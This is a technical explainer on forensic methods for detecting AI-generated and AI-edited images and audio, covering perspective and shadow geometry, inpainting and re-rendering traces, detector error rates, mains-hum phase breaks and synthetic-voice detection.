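Scene geometry stays useful as evidence for longer than pixel traces and survives changes that destroy them. Straight lines stay straight when a program compresses or resizes a picture, or when somebody photographs it on a flat screen. Geometry can therefore expose a synthetic picture that carries a real camera's fingerprint because it was rephotographed.

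Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, starts from how a camera projects a scene. A point at position $(X, Y, Z)$, where $Z$ is its distance in front of the camera, lands in the picture at $(fX/Z,\ fY/Z)$, where $f$ is the focal length. Now follow a straight edge that starts at $(X_0, Y_0, Z_0)$ and runs in the direction $(a, b, c)$. After a distance $t$ along the edge, the point in the picture is

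$$\left(\frac{f(X_0 + ta)}{Z_0 + tc},\ \frac{f(Y_0 + tb)}{Z_0 + tc}\right)$$

As $t$ grows, this approaches $(fa/c,\ fb/c)$, which depends on the edge's direction but not on where it starts. Parallel edges that run away from the camera therefore all converge on the same point in the picture, called their *vanishing point*.

For example, a picture might show a kitchen with a tiled floor and a counter that runs parallel to the tiles. Positions are in pixels from the bottom left corner.

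1. The examiner marks two points on one line between the tiles, at (100, 0) and (300, 200), and two on another, at (900, 0) and (700, 200). The lines through these pairs cross at (500, 400).
2. A third tile line passes through (500, 0) and (500, 200). Extended upwards, it also reaches (500, 400), so the floor is consistent with itself.
3. The examiner marks the two long edges of the counter top. One passes through (900, 300) and (800, 350), the other through (900, 150) and (800, 250). They cross at (600, 450), more than 100 pixels from the vanishing point of the tiles.
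4. The counter might simply be askew. To check, the examiner finds the vanishing point of the tile lines that run across the floor, and draws a line through the floor's two vanishing points. The edges of any level surface must meet somewhere on this line. Here it lies at a height of 400 all the way across, and the edges of the counter meet 50 pixels above it.
5. The examiner marks all the points again several times. If the crossing points move by only a few pixels, careless marking cannot explain a gap of 50.

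With three or more lines, small errors mean that they will not cross at exactly one point. Farid then takes the point $v$ for which the sum

$$E(v) = \sum_i \left(n_i \cdot (v - p_i)\right)^2$$

is smallest. Here $p_i$ is a point on line $i$ and $n_i$ is a direction at right angles to it, so each term is the squared distance from $v$ to one line. A small total can come from marking errors or slight lens distortion. A large one probably means that the scene is physically impossible.

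The shadow test for pasted objects relies on the same geometry. Lines drawn from points on a shadow through the matching points on the object should meet at the image of the light. If the light is behind the camera, the lines meet in the lower half of the picture plane and run the other way, from object to shadow. For a flat mirror, the lines that join points on an object to their reflections are parallel in the room, so they too should meet at one point in the image.

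Farid applied these tests to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. In 25 pictures of kitchens, the tile lines met within a few pixels of where they should, but the perspective of the counters never matched that of the floor. In 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, the shadows were never consistent with a single light. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a mirror, the reflection was obviously wrong. The model had no three-dimensional scene to draw from, so the parts of each picture were plausible individually but inconsistent with one another.

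The pattern of inconsistencies in a picture can help distinguish synthesis from editing. A single stray shadow line suggests a pasted object. If the shadow lines of most objects disagree with one another, as in the cube pictures, the scene is more likely to be generated.

Passing the test shows much less. Traditional computer graphics calculate light and perspective from a three-dimensional model, so a rendered scene passes even though no camera recorded it. Farid also lists practical limits in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*. Only distinct features, such as the corner of a cube, can be matched reliably to their shadows, and when lines are nearly parallel, small errors can move the crossing point a long way. Many pictures have no clear shadows, mirrors or parallel edges. In *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, Farid notes that software could not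 yet pair the points automatically. A person has to do it, so the method does not scale to the number of images uploaded each day.

### Geometry as generators improve

Farid warned in 2022 that larger models might eventually learn consistent perspective, so DALL·E 2's 25 failures in 25 should not be assumed to apply to a generator from 2026. Generators still made perspective errors in late 2025, when *ControlVP* (2025) offered a way to correct them. The user supplies the outlines of buildings, and the method pulls the edges in the generated picture towards the right vanishing points. A forger could use such a tool to remove the evidence the examiner is looking for.

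In May 2026, *Science* published a profile of Farid with a guide showing how the reflection lines in a generated picture failed to meet. FlowingData's *Poor geometry in deepfake images* (2026) jokingly guessed that the lesson would stay useful for a week or perhaps a month, but that guess concerned errors people can see with their own eyes. Farid was still enthusiastic about the method, saying in the profile, "Shadows are amazing. Lighting is amazing. Geometry is amazing" (quoted in Longreads, 2026).

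His remarks a month later were gloomier. According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile, he had begun to fail his own tests for telling real material from AI creations. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that he said deepfakes were now evading tools he had built.

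These remarks are consistent if Farid has lost confidence in judging images by eye but not in measuring them. He told his students at Berkeley that he remained confident in his abilities, but that each investigation takes time, while a fake can have its effect within 20 minutes. Courts can usually wait for measurements, but newsrooms often cannot. His loss of confidence in his own eyes still matters to examiners because much of the official guidance depends on visual inspection.

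### Hands, hair and skin

SWGDE's 2025 image guide tells examiners to establish that a picture is computer-generated by studying the people in it. It lists the places where skin touches skin or an object, fine detail such as hair and creases, skin translucency, pores and blemishes, and the number and quality of features such as fingers and ears. It also warns that someone may darken a scene to hide flaws.

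Good evidence supported this list when generators were weaker. Zhang and colleagues had people mark every visibly wrong area in 10,168 generated images, at about a minute per image. In pictures of whole people, the errors clustered around the head, neck, hands and feet. In faces, they clustered around and below the chin, where the model had to generate things like necklaces and collars.

But the purpose of that study was to repair the errors. Its software finds a malformed hand, enlarges the area, generates it again and puts it back. Developers have had good reason to fix the flaws that ordinary users notice first, so this kind of evidence is likely to disappear sooner than geometric evidence. The guide partly supports this, since it also says that a single generated frame of a person could in theory pass as real to a human viewer.

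In a test by Rettinger and colleagues, one investigator using only zoom judged 150 pictures with 94% accuracy, while the best of three automated detectors reached 79%. The investigator relied most often on flaws in the eyes and mouth, such as irises of different colours or teeth without gaps. However, the test had only one viewer, and most of the pictures came from generators that are several years old, such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney 6. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well the same person would judge pictures from GPT-Image 2.

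A hand that melts into a cup is good evidence that software made at least that area, and so is a hand with six fingers, which is very rare in people. Neither flaw shows that software made the rest of the image, because somebody may have regenerated only the hand. A normal hand is almost no evidence that the picture came from a camera, especially since a forger can generate twenty versions and publish the best one.

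### False alarms and missed pictures

Phones smooth skin, remove noise, merge exposures and sharpen edges, and people then add filters or enlarge the result. Each step can make a genuine photograph look more like a generated one, with less random noise and more regular texture. A detector may then flag the photograph as synthetic. An examiner who also finds no sensor fingerprint could wrongly treat the two findings as independent support for synthesis, when the same processing can cause both.

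In tests by Jiang and colleagues, DINO-Det wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine photographs and PROBE about 12%. These rates are averages over attractive photographs from the web, so they don't measure the rate for heavily processed pictures, which could well be higher. The three online detectors that Rettinger and colleagues tested flagged 7% to 8% of genuine pictures, in a sample of only 60.

To estimate how often a detector wrongly flags genuine photographs, an analyst can test it on genuine photographs from the same phone model, with the same filters and the same route through messaging apps. If the detector flags none of 100 such photographs, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Geometry is also a useful check because smoothing and filters do not move vanishing points, although software that straightens a wide-angle view can bend some lines.

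An image may be wholly synthetic even if a detector finds no generator trace. Compression may have removed the trace, or the detector may be unable to recognise that generator. All three online detectors missed all ten pictures made with HeyGen, a commercial service that generates video presenters.

When DINO-Det was tested on Nano Banana 2 pictures and genuine photographs, its "generated" verdicts were stronger evidence than its "real" verdicts. It flagged 29% of the synthetic pictures and about 5% of the photographs as generated, so that verdict was between five and six times as common for the synthetic pictures. It labeled 95% of the photographs and 71% of the synthetic pictures as real, so that verdict was only 1.3 times as common for the photographs. A "generated" verdict would therefore be worth reporting, with its limits, but a "real" verdict is very weak evidence that a picture is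 genuine.

SWGDE allows an examiner to conclude, after a thorough examination, that a picture is unlikely to be digitally created. UniFD failed to flag any of the Nano Banana 2 pictures in the benchmark as synthetic, so an examiner relying on it alone would have wrongly reached that conclusion for all of them.

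## Real images reworked by generative models

Many people give a generative model a photograph and ask it to remove a car, change the weather or sharpen a face. The result still shows a scene that a camera recorded, but the model may have generated some or all of its pixels.

For most forensic tests, the number of new pixels matters more than how much the scene changed. One tool can remove a whole building and leave the pixels around it untouched, while another can replace every pixel without changing anything a viewer would notice.

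### How a model fills a region

Suppose someone selects a car in a street photograph and prompts Stable Diffusion to replace it with an empty parking space. The model's encoder shrinks the photograph to a small internal grid, replacing the 192 colour values in each block of eight by eight pixels (three per pixel) with four numbers. The model then puts random noise in the grid cells that cover the car and removes the noise in steps, guided by the text and the surrounding cells. The decoder then expands the whole grid into a full-size image.

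Four numbers can record a block's colour and rough texture, but not the random grain of its 64 pixels. Developers train the encoder and decoder partly by penalising the squared difference between the original and restored pictures. Suppose grain is equally likely to make a pixel one level brighter or darker. If the decoder always makes the pixel brighter, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. If it leaves the grain out, the error is always 1. Training therefore favours leaving out detail that the decoder cannot predict, such as the camera's sensor fingerprint. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* makes this argument in general form, and reports that models lose fine detail even when their training also rewards realistic texture.

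Some inpainting programs save the decoder's whole output, so even the area outside the selected region consists of new pixels, although it looks the same. Others copy the original photograph back everywhere except the selected region, which leaves a generated patch in an otherwise untouched picture. *TGIF* (2024), a collection of about 75,000 inpainted pictures, includes both kinds, labelled "fully regenerated" and "spliced". A fully regenerated picture is a re-rendered recording, even if the user only wanted to change one object.

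*TGIF2*, which extends that collection, measured how much the supposedly unchanged part of an image differs from the original. The average difference works out to about 6 brightness levels out of 256 for two versions of FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs. It is about 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 32 for Stable Diffusion XL, which discolours the whole picture. A sensor fingerprint of 1% changes a pixel with a brightness of 100 by one level, so even the smallest of these differences is several times larger.

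| What the model did | Capture traces | Edit traces | Generator traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated a patch, which the program pasted into the untouched photograph | Present outside the patch, missing inside it | A break in noise, fingerprint and compression history at the edge of the patch | Inside the patch only |
| Re-encoded the whole picture while changing one region | Mostly gone everywhere | No clear break, only slight differences between the changed region and the rest | Everywhere |
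| Enlarged or enhanced the whole photograph | Weak or gone | Weaker traces of any earlier edit | Everywhere |

The perspective and shadows of the original scene usually survive in all of these pictures, so the geometric tests still apply.

### Finding the changed region

*TGIF2* used six models to change part of each of 3,124 photographs: Adobe Firefly, two versions of Stable Diffusion and three of FLUX.1. The changed region followed the outline of an object, a box around the object, or a random rectangle. The full collection contains about 272,000 altered pictures. The study then tested how well eight localisation models could mark the changed region. The table shows the average F1 scores of the three localisation models that did best on spliced pictures.

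| Localisation model | Spliced pictures | Fully regenerated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

CAT-Net's collapse is the easiest to explain, since re-encoding the whole picture destroys the JPEG compression traces that it relies on.

Some of the detectors also seem to respond to objects themselves. On spliced pictures from one version of FLUX.1, TruFor's score fell from 0.73 to 0.58 when the changed region was a random rectangle instead of an object. CAT-Net's score did not fall.

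Further training on fully regenerated pictures raised MMFusion's average on them from 0.13 to 0.74, so re-rendering leaves some difference between the changed region and the rest. However, one model further trained only on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL scored at most 0.19 on pictures from any other generator, and an examiner seldom knows which generator a forger used.

The extra training could also produce misleading maps. In one test picture, the generator had changed a random box containing a sign in the background. A version of TruFor trained further on object edits missed the box and marked a tennis racket that was the same as in the original photograph.

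Detectors that score the whole picture do better on fully regenerated pictures, because the generator traces are everywhere. B-Free, designed with inpainting in mind, separated Stable Diffusion's regenerated pictures from photographs almost perfectly, but scored between 0.85 and 0.88 (0.5 is guessing) on those from FLUX.1. Of 17 detectors, 11 scored above 0.8 on at least one of the two Stable Diffusion models, but only four did so on all three versions of FLUX.1. These detectors cannot show which part of a picture changed. They also consistently fail on spliced pictures, so *TGIF2* left those out of the comparison.

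### Restoring the original background

A detector that recognised generated objects would respond to them regardless of what surrounded them. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tests this with 30,000 sets of three pictures. Each set has a real photograph, an inpainted version in which the model re-rendered every pixel, and a copy of that version with the original pixels restored outside the changed region. The generated content is identical in both edited versions. Half of the changed regions cover less than about 4% of the picture.

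The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of real and edited pictures. The researchers tested the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine on 1,000 images each.

| Detector | Whole picture re-rendered | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% |

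An accuracy of 55% is close to guessing, but nearly all the errors were missed edits. Corvi2023 detected 89% of the re-rendered edits but only 11% of those with the original background, and it flagged about 0.5% of the real photographs. A flag from this detector would therefore still be strong evidence of editing, but a clean result would be almost no evidence that a photograph is unedited, because 89% of the edits with the original background also got one.

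B-Free's 81.1% accuracy depends on the larger edits. Accuracy fell to 56% where the changed region covered 20% of the picture or less, as it did in about three-quarters of the collection.

The researchers then varied one ingredient at a time to find out what Corvi2023 was responding to.

| Picture | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the encoder and decoder, with nothing generated | 91% |
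| Original object, re-rendered background | 88% |
| Generated object, re-rendered background | 89% |
| Generated object, original background | 11% |

Swapping a generated object for the real one barely changed the result, whereas swapping the background changed it from 89% to 11%. In another test, the detector was 94.9% accurate when given only the part of each picture outside the intended edit, compared with 94.2% when given the whole picture. So this detector mostly detects whether a picture has been through a decoder, which is useful but different from finding the edit.

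Pictures that combine a generated patch with the original background are already common, because several popular editing programs have a standard option to restore that background. All the Firefly pictures in *TGIF2*, for example, are spliced this way. A user who is not trying to hide an edit can therefore still make one that most detectors miss.

Training on pictures with restored backgrounds helped only a little. The study gives detailed results for two models, and the better one reached 75% accuracy on new examples. People did not do much better than the detectors. In a test, 153 participants correctly judged 64% of the fully re-rendered edits and 56% of those with the original background. The difference came largely from faces, where re-rendering can visibly distort an eye or a mouth outside the changed region.

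### Why small edits vanish

A 12-megapixel photograph is typically 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, so a generated patch of 512 by 512 pixels covers about 2% of it.

Many detectors shrink each picture to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. In a 4,000 by 3,000 photo, this reduces a generated patch of 512 by 512 pixels to about 29 by 38. Each new pixel averages about 240 old ones, which reduces random noise about fifteenfold and nearly erases any ripple that repeats every two pixels. The patch still covers 2% of the picture but has lost nearly all the fine texture that could reveal its origin.

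Cropping avoids the blurring but can miss the patch. The model by Gallina and colleagues uses a 518-by-518-pixel square from the centre of the picture, also about 2% of a 12-megapixel photograph. If the patch is equally likely to be anywhere, it overlaps that square only about 12% of the time. The researchers report failures on pictures where most of the changed region fell outside the crop.

An examiner can instead cut the photograph into tiles and test each one at full size. Tiles of 224 by 224 pixels would cover the picture in an 18 by 14 grid, or 252 tiles, and the patch would fill about five of them. But if each tile has a 1% false positive rate and errors are independent, a genuine photograph has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm across the 252 tests. A cluster of neighbouring flagged tiles is much better evidence than a single one, although an area of sky or blurred wall can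 produce a cluster too.

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, a December 2025 study, measured how the size of the inpainted region affects detection. The researchers trained three detectors on photographs and wholly synthetic pictures from many generators, with no inpainted examples. They then tested the detectors on about 337,000 inpainted pictures and 31,000 real ones, shrinking each picture without cropping it. When the inpainted region covered less than 5% of the picture, all three detectors performed close to chance. The best one, built on a general-purpose image model called DINOv3, matched its results on wholly synthetic pictures only once the region covered about 65%.

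Re-rendering the whole picture can make an edit detectable even when the edited region is small. On the regenerated pictures in *TGIF*, the same detector scored 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.92 for Stable Diffusion XL, although most edited regions were small. Its score fell to 0.69 when the test also included spliced pictures. On the FLUX.1 pictures in *TGIF2*, it scored 0.52.

One of the study's comparisons seems to point the other way, but it is poor evidence that re-rendered edits are harder to detect. The best detector scored 0.71 on masked inpainting, where a program fills only the chosen region, and 0.60 on full regeneration. However, the two groups differ in how much of the picture was edited. LaMa and the other programs used only for masked inpainting changed 56% of the picture on average, whereas the FLUX.1 models changed 5.5%. The study also counts Firefly as full regeneration,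 although its pictures are spliced.

### Photographs re-rendered without any change

A person can also pass a photograph through an encoder and decoder without asking for any change. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2024) studies this process, called "laundering" because someone could use it to make a photograph of a real crime look synthetic. The risk is serious in cases like SWGDE's first example, where police ask whether the child in a picture is real. If investigators trusted a detector's "synthetic" verdict, they might stop looking for a real victim.

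In one study, researchers re-rendered 1,081 photographs of faces with four versions of Stable Diffusion. A detector that had never been trained on such pictures scored the great majority as synthetic.

They then trained two detectors to work in sequence. The first separates untouched photographs from generated and re-rendered pictures. It flagged nearly all the generated and re-rendered pictures, along with 5.7% of the untouched photographs. The second sorts the flagged pictures into re-rendered photographs and pictures made from text. It recognised 95% of the re-rendered photographs and mislabelled 3% of the pictures made from text.

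Re-rendered photographs can be told apart from pictures made from text because their frequency spectra differ. A re-rendered photograph keeps a spectrum much like a camera's, with added bright dots from the decoder's enlarging steps. Pictures made from text usually had a more spread-out spectrum. This difference is rare pixel evidence of whether a picture full of generator traces began as a camera recording.

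The method is not yet ready for casework. The test pictures were all faces, from the same four generators as the training pictures. The researchers left out photographs that a model had changed slightly, which are probably more common than perfect copies. When they halved the size of the pictures, the share of re-rendered photographs that the second detector recognised fell from 95% to 62%. The second detector can only label a picture "re-rendered" or "made from text", so it will mislabel any untouched photograph that reaches it by mistake.

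Mandelli and colleagues also tested whether camera traces survive. A program that identifies a photograph's camera model was right 96% of the time on untouched pictures from 28 models, and between 39% and 57% of the time after re-rendering. A random guess among 28 models would be right less than 4% of the time, so some information about the camera evidently survives, perhaps in the colours and tones, although the researchers describe most of these results as equivalent to random guessing. This information may help to suggest that a camera was involved, but it cannot identify an individual device as a sensor fingerprint can.

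### AI enlargement and enhancement

Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction turns every pixel into 16. An ordinary program calculates the extra pixels by blending neighbouring ones, so the result looks soft. An AI enlarger adds texture like that in the pictures it was trained on. With an AI enlarger, a face 30 pixels wide in security footage becomes 120 pixels wide and may have clear eyelashes. Those eyelashes come mainly from the training pictures, although the position of the head comes from the camera.

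Enlarging a picture with a generative model also re-renders it. The old eight-pixel JPEG grid becomes a faint 32-pixel one, the sensor fingerprint is stretched and mostly covered by new texture, and the enlarger leaves its own regular patterns across the whole frame. *TGIF2* found that Real-ESRGAN, a popular free enlarger, significantly weakened the traces in edited pictures that both localisation models and whole-picture detectors use. Someone who enhances a picture for clarity can therefore hide an earlier edit by accident.

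Inpainting changes a chosen region, but enhancement can alter small details anywhere in the picture, leaving no boundary to find. A blurred number plate may come out as a sharp but wrong number, which matters if a party offers enhanced video in court.

An examiner who can get the smaller original of an enhanced picture should work from that. It also helps to shrink the enhanced version to the original's size and compare the two. Invented eyelashes mostly disappear at that size, but an added or missing object still shows. Without the original, the examiner may not know the picture was enhanced.

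### Models with three categories

Some researchers have trained models to sort pictures into real, tampered and wholly synthetic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *So-Fake*, collected about 650,000 pictures of each kind for this purpose. Each tampered picture is a photograph with a region changed, and comes with a mask of that region. To keep subjects similar across the three kinds, the researchers made many of the synthetic pictures by having a program describe a real photograph and a generator make a new picture from the description.

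Such a model ends with one number $z$ for each class. A standard formula, called softmax, turns the three numbers into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

If the model's scores for real, tampered and synthetic are 2, 1 and 0, the corresponding shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model classifies the image as real. Training raises the share of the correct class.

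Gallina and colleagues at the University of Padova published a detector in September 2026. They trained a small classifier on top of a large general-purpose image model, which they left unchanged. If the classifier labels an image "tampered", another small network maps the changed region. The classifier correctly classified 92.4% of images in the main *So-Fake* collection.

The researchers scored the maps by intersection over union, which is the area marked correctly divided by the total area that was either marked or actually changed. If a model marks 80,000 pixels, 60,000 of them correctly, and 100,000 were actually changed, it scores 60,000/120,000, or 50%. The Padova maps averaged 77.8%. That average covers every tampered picture in the test, including those the classifier had missed, which would get no map in casework.

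*EviDet* (November 2026) adds a check on where the answer comes from. The model maps the areas that support a verdict of "fake". During training, it is penalized unless the verdict holds when only those areas remain and weakens when they are removed. After training, removing the marked areas lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.05 for random areas. An examiner can therefore see which parts of a picture produced the answer, though this does not show that the answer is right. On SID-Set, a collection of 100,000 pictures of each kind, the model was 99.4% accurate.

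Detectors score lower on images from generators that were absent from their training. The model by Huang and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 72.0% on pictures from five social networks and 15 commercial generators that were absent from its training. Gallina and colleagues list its accuracy as 93.2% on their main collection. *EviDet* averaged 97.7% on four unfamiliar generators in a simpler test, where it only had to separate real from fake. Three of the four were later versions of the Stable Diffusion model used in training, and its accuracy on the fourth, FLUX.1, was 92.4%.

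None of the three classes fits a photograph that a generative model has re-rendered without changing the scene. The photograph is no longer untouched, it has no changed region for a mask to mark, and it is not wholly synthetic because a camera recorded the scene. The classifier's scores for the three classes must still add up to 1, so it can assign a high score to one class even though all three are misleading.

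Edits that regenerate the whole image are also hard to label. They count as tampered, but the mask marks only the region the user meant to change, even though every pixel is new. Training on many such images rewards the detector for treating a re-rendered background as untouched, while a detector trained on none may well call them wholly synthetic.

Changes to a whole scene are harder still to classify. McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence* (2026), assembled 1,505 pictures of the kinds that people submit to courts, such as surveillance frames, dashcam stills and phone photographs. In 349 of them, a consumer AI tool changed the weather, lighting, time of day or number of people throughout a real picture. A dashcam frame with added snow shows real cars on a real road, but the snow is synthetic. "Tampered" is the nearest of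 the three labels, but a map of the changed region would cover almost the whole picture.

A fourth class for re-rendered photographs, like the one Mandelli and colleagues used, would help, but it would not cover every mixture, since someone can enlarge a photograph with AI and then paste in a generated object.

### When a detector flags a photograph of a real event

An AI-image detector may score a photograph of a protest at 0.97 even though several witnesses and other cameras confirm that the protest took place. The score and the witness accounts can both be accurate, because the photographer may have put a real picture through an AI tool.

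In the experiment with Corvi2023, the detector flagged 91% of photographs that a model had re-rendered without changing what they showed, 89% of inpainted pictures with a re-rendered background, and 1% of untouched photographs. A flag was about 90 times as common for a re-rendered photograph as for an untouched one, so in that setting it would be very strong evidence that a model had re-rendered the picture. It would be no evidence that the scene was false, because flags were almost equally common whether or not the model had changed what the picture showed.

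Those rates come from one detector and a few older open generators. McConvey and colleagues tested four public detectors on their 2026 collection, which includes pictures made with tools such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The best detector flagged 47% of the manipulated or fabricated pictures and 22% of the authentic ones, a ratio of only about two to one. An examiner should not report generative processing on such weak evidence without other findings.

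If findings such as a decoder's regular pattern across the whole frame and a missing sensor fingerprint support generative processing, the examiner can say that a model probably produced the pixels. The pixels seldom show whether the model started from a photograph or from text, so the examiner should state this limit and not call the picture wholly synthetic on this evidence. The examiner also should not call the picture unaltered just because the event happened, since a model could have added a weapon to a photograph of a real protest.

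Forensic Focus' *Deepfake Forensics*, which describes a workflow from the forensic software company Amped Software, treats a detector's result as a lead and suggests asking whether the relevant part of the picture is reliable. For example, a sharpened photograph of a lorry at a protest may be reliable evidence that the lorry was there, but not of the number on its plate.

With an earlier copy of the photograph, an examiner can identify specific changes, whatever the detector's score was. For example, if a protester holds a placard in the earlier copy and a gun in the later one, the examiner can report that this part of the picture was changed.

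## Applying the tests to sound and video

Sound and video have a timeline, so an examiner can ask when something changed as well as where. Several traces should be continuous throughout the recording, and a break in one is equivalent to a shifted JPEG grid in a photograph.

### Breaks in the mains hum

A recorder plugged into the mains, or a microphone close to wiring, often picks up a hum at the frequency of the electricity supply, which is 50 hertz (cycles a second) in Europe and 60 in North America. The hum continues regardless of what anyone says. SWGDE's *Electric Network Frequency Discussion Paper* (2014) includes checking the continuity of stable tones like this one as part of a robust authentication method.

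At 50 Hz, one cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. The hum's phase is its position within the cycle, measured from 0 to 360 degrees, so it advances by 18 degrees every millisecond. If someone removes $t$ seconds, the phase jumps at the join by

$$\Delta\varphi = 360^\circ \times 50 \times t$$

after whole turns are subtracted. Cutting 1.005 seconds removes 50.25 cycles. The 50 whole cycles make no difference, and the remaining quarter leaves a jump of 90 degrees. Cutting exactly one second removes 50 whole cycles and leaves no jump at all. A forger who cuts wherever the sentence requires will produce a jump of a more or less random size, and about one cut in 18 will happen to leave a jump of less than 10 degrees in either direction.

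*Audio Tampering Detection Based on Shallow and Deep Feature Representation Learning* (2022) describes how a program measures this. The program filters out everything except a narrow band around the mains frequency, then calculates the phase and frequency of what remains from moment to moment. The mains frequency varies slightly around 50 Hz. At 50.02 Hz, the phase gains 7.2 degrees a second on a perfect 50 Hz tone. On a chart, this gain appears as a gentle slope, and a cut appears as a step.

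The hum usually has weaker copies at multiples of its frequency, called harmonics, and *ENF phase discontinuity detection based on multi-harmonics analysis* tests each one for jumps in phase. A barely visible jump of 10 degrees at 50 Hz becomes a clearer 30 degrees at 150 Hz. Harmonics are also useful for recorded phone calls, because traditional telephone lines carry little sound below about 300 Hz. They don't help when a cut removes a whole number of cycles of the hum, because that leaves no jump at any harmonic.

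A jump in the mains hum is good evidence that the recording is not continuous, but it doesn't show why, since pausing the recorder produces a jump just as a later edit would. An unbroken hum is weaker evidence against editing than it seems, because someone can lay new words over one continuous background. A missing hum means very little, since a phone running on its battery in a park may pick up none.

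Mains hum can occasionally help show whether a recording is synthetic. The supply frequency varies in the same way across a whole grid, so an examiner with a log of it can check whether the hum in a recording matches the claimed date and time. A match is evidence that a device picked up the hum at that time, though the voice may still have come from elsewhere. Such logs are usually hard to get.

### Background noise and codec frames

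Every room has its own background noise, such as ventilation, traffic and echo, and the microphone adds hiss. The examiner measures this noise in the gaps between words, where an abrupt change in its level or character suggests a join. But many phones suppress noise when nobody is speaking, and some recorders turn up the volume in quiet stretches, so the background can also rise and fall in an untouched recording. Test recordings from the same phone model show what is normal. A noise change is much stronger evidence if the hum's phase jumps at the same instant, because noise suppression should not shift the phase.

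A spectrogram, which plots the strength of each frequency over time, makes many of these changes visible. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services reported in 2024 that the digital forensics expert Lars Daniel had used one to find 80 edit points in a recording that the prosecution played at an assault trial. The defendant's girlfriend said she had made the recording secretly. The defendant was acquitted on all counts, but the verdict doesn't confirm that there were 80 edits. Even if there were, they don't show whether a model generated any of the words.

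Compression leaves another regular pattern. AAC, an audio format that many phones use, compresses a recording in steps of 1,024 samples, called frames. Suppose the frames begin at samples 0, 1,024, 2,048 and so on, and someone removes 10,000 samples (just under a quarter of a second at the usual rate) and saves the file again. The old frames that follow the cut now begin 240 samples after multiples of 1,024.

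A program can find the first compression's frames by trying all 1,024 possible alignments. At the right one, unusually many values are at or near zero because the first compression rounded them. If the best alignment changes partway through, someone has probably removed or inserted something there. A cut of random length has one chance in 1,024 of leaving the frames aligned. However, some trimming programs drop whole frames without recompressing, which keeps the rest aligned, and heavy compression afterwards can hide the original frames. Regular frames are not evidence that a microphone recorded the sound, because speech made by a model and saved as AAC has them too.

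### Signs of a synthetic voice

Many current voice models use a neural codec, a pair of trained networks that turn sound into a sequence of codes and back. The voice model predicts the codes for the typed words in the target's voice, and the decoder turns them into a waveform. As with image models, the decoder leaves faint, regular patterns in everything it produces.

Some signs of a cloned voice are easier to notice. It may speak for a long time without breathing, keep an unnaturally even tone, or cut off the end of a word. The gaps between words may be runs of samples that are exactly zero, which a microphone in a real room seldom produces. But each of these signs also has an innocent explanation. For example, podcast editors routinely remove breaths, and noise suppression can reduce a pause to digital silence. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026)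 cites a finding that listeners recognise current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time.

Trained detectors do far better when a model made the whole clip. Selvarajan's team at the company Neural Defend tested its own detector on 5.6 million clips from ten public collections. On ASVspoof 5, a standard collection that includes compressed and telephone audio, the detector identified 99.94% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flagged 0.16% of the real ones.

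The detector did much worse under other conditions. Playing the clips through a loudspeaker and re-recording them cut the share of fakes it caught from 99.84% to 57.6%. Like photographing a screen, this produces a real recording of a false event. Replayed genuine speech still passed 99.4% of the time, so in that test an "AI-generated" verdict remained useful, but a "genuine" verdict lost most of its value. In another collection, the detector flagged 22.3% of real Polish speech as synthetic, so an "AI-generated" verdict on a disputed Polish recording would need a lot of supporting evidence.

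Sound can also be re-rendered without changing the words, by passing a genuine recording through a neural codec. One of the collections counts real speech rebuilt this way as fake, and the detector flagged 98.6% of the fakes in that collection. ASVspoof 5 instead treats the neural codec EnCodec as a form of compression and applies it to both real and synthetic speech. The detector was 99.8% accurate there, so it must have classified nearly all the real speech as genuine. Its result for a genuine recording that has been through a neural codec evidently depends on the codec or on how the detector's developers labelled such files. An examiner who gets an "AI-generated" result therefore can't assume that the person never said the words.

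### A few cloned words in a real recording

Replacing a few words is often enough to change what a recording means. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of turning "I won the election" into "I stole the election". It describes several ways to make such a change, and each leaves different traces.

| How the recording was made | Breaks in hum, noise or codec frames | Generator traces |
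|---|---|---|
| Real speech cut and rejoined | Likely at each join | None |
| Cloned words pasted into a real recording | Likely at each join | Only in the cloned words |
| Words generated to fit the surrounding sound, whole file rebuilt by a codec | Few or none | Throughout |
| Whole clip generated | None, unless somebody edited it afterwards | Throughout |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio*, built PartialSpoof, the first collection of partly synthetic clips. They replaced random stretches of real speech with synthetic stretches of about the same length, and put real stretches into synthetic clips. They compared detectors by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real clips. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%.

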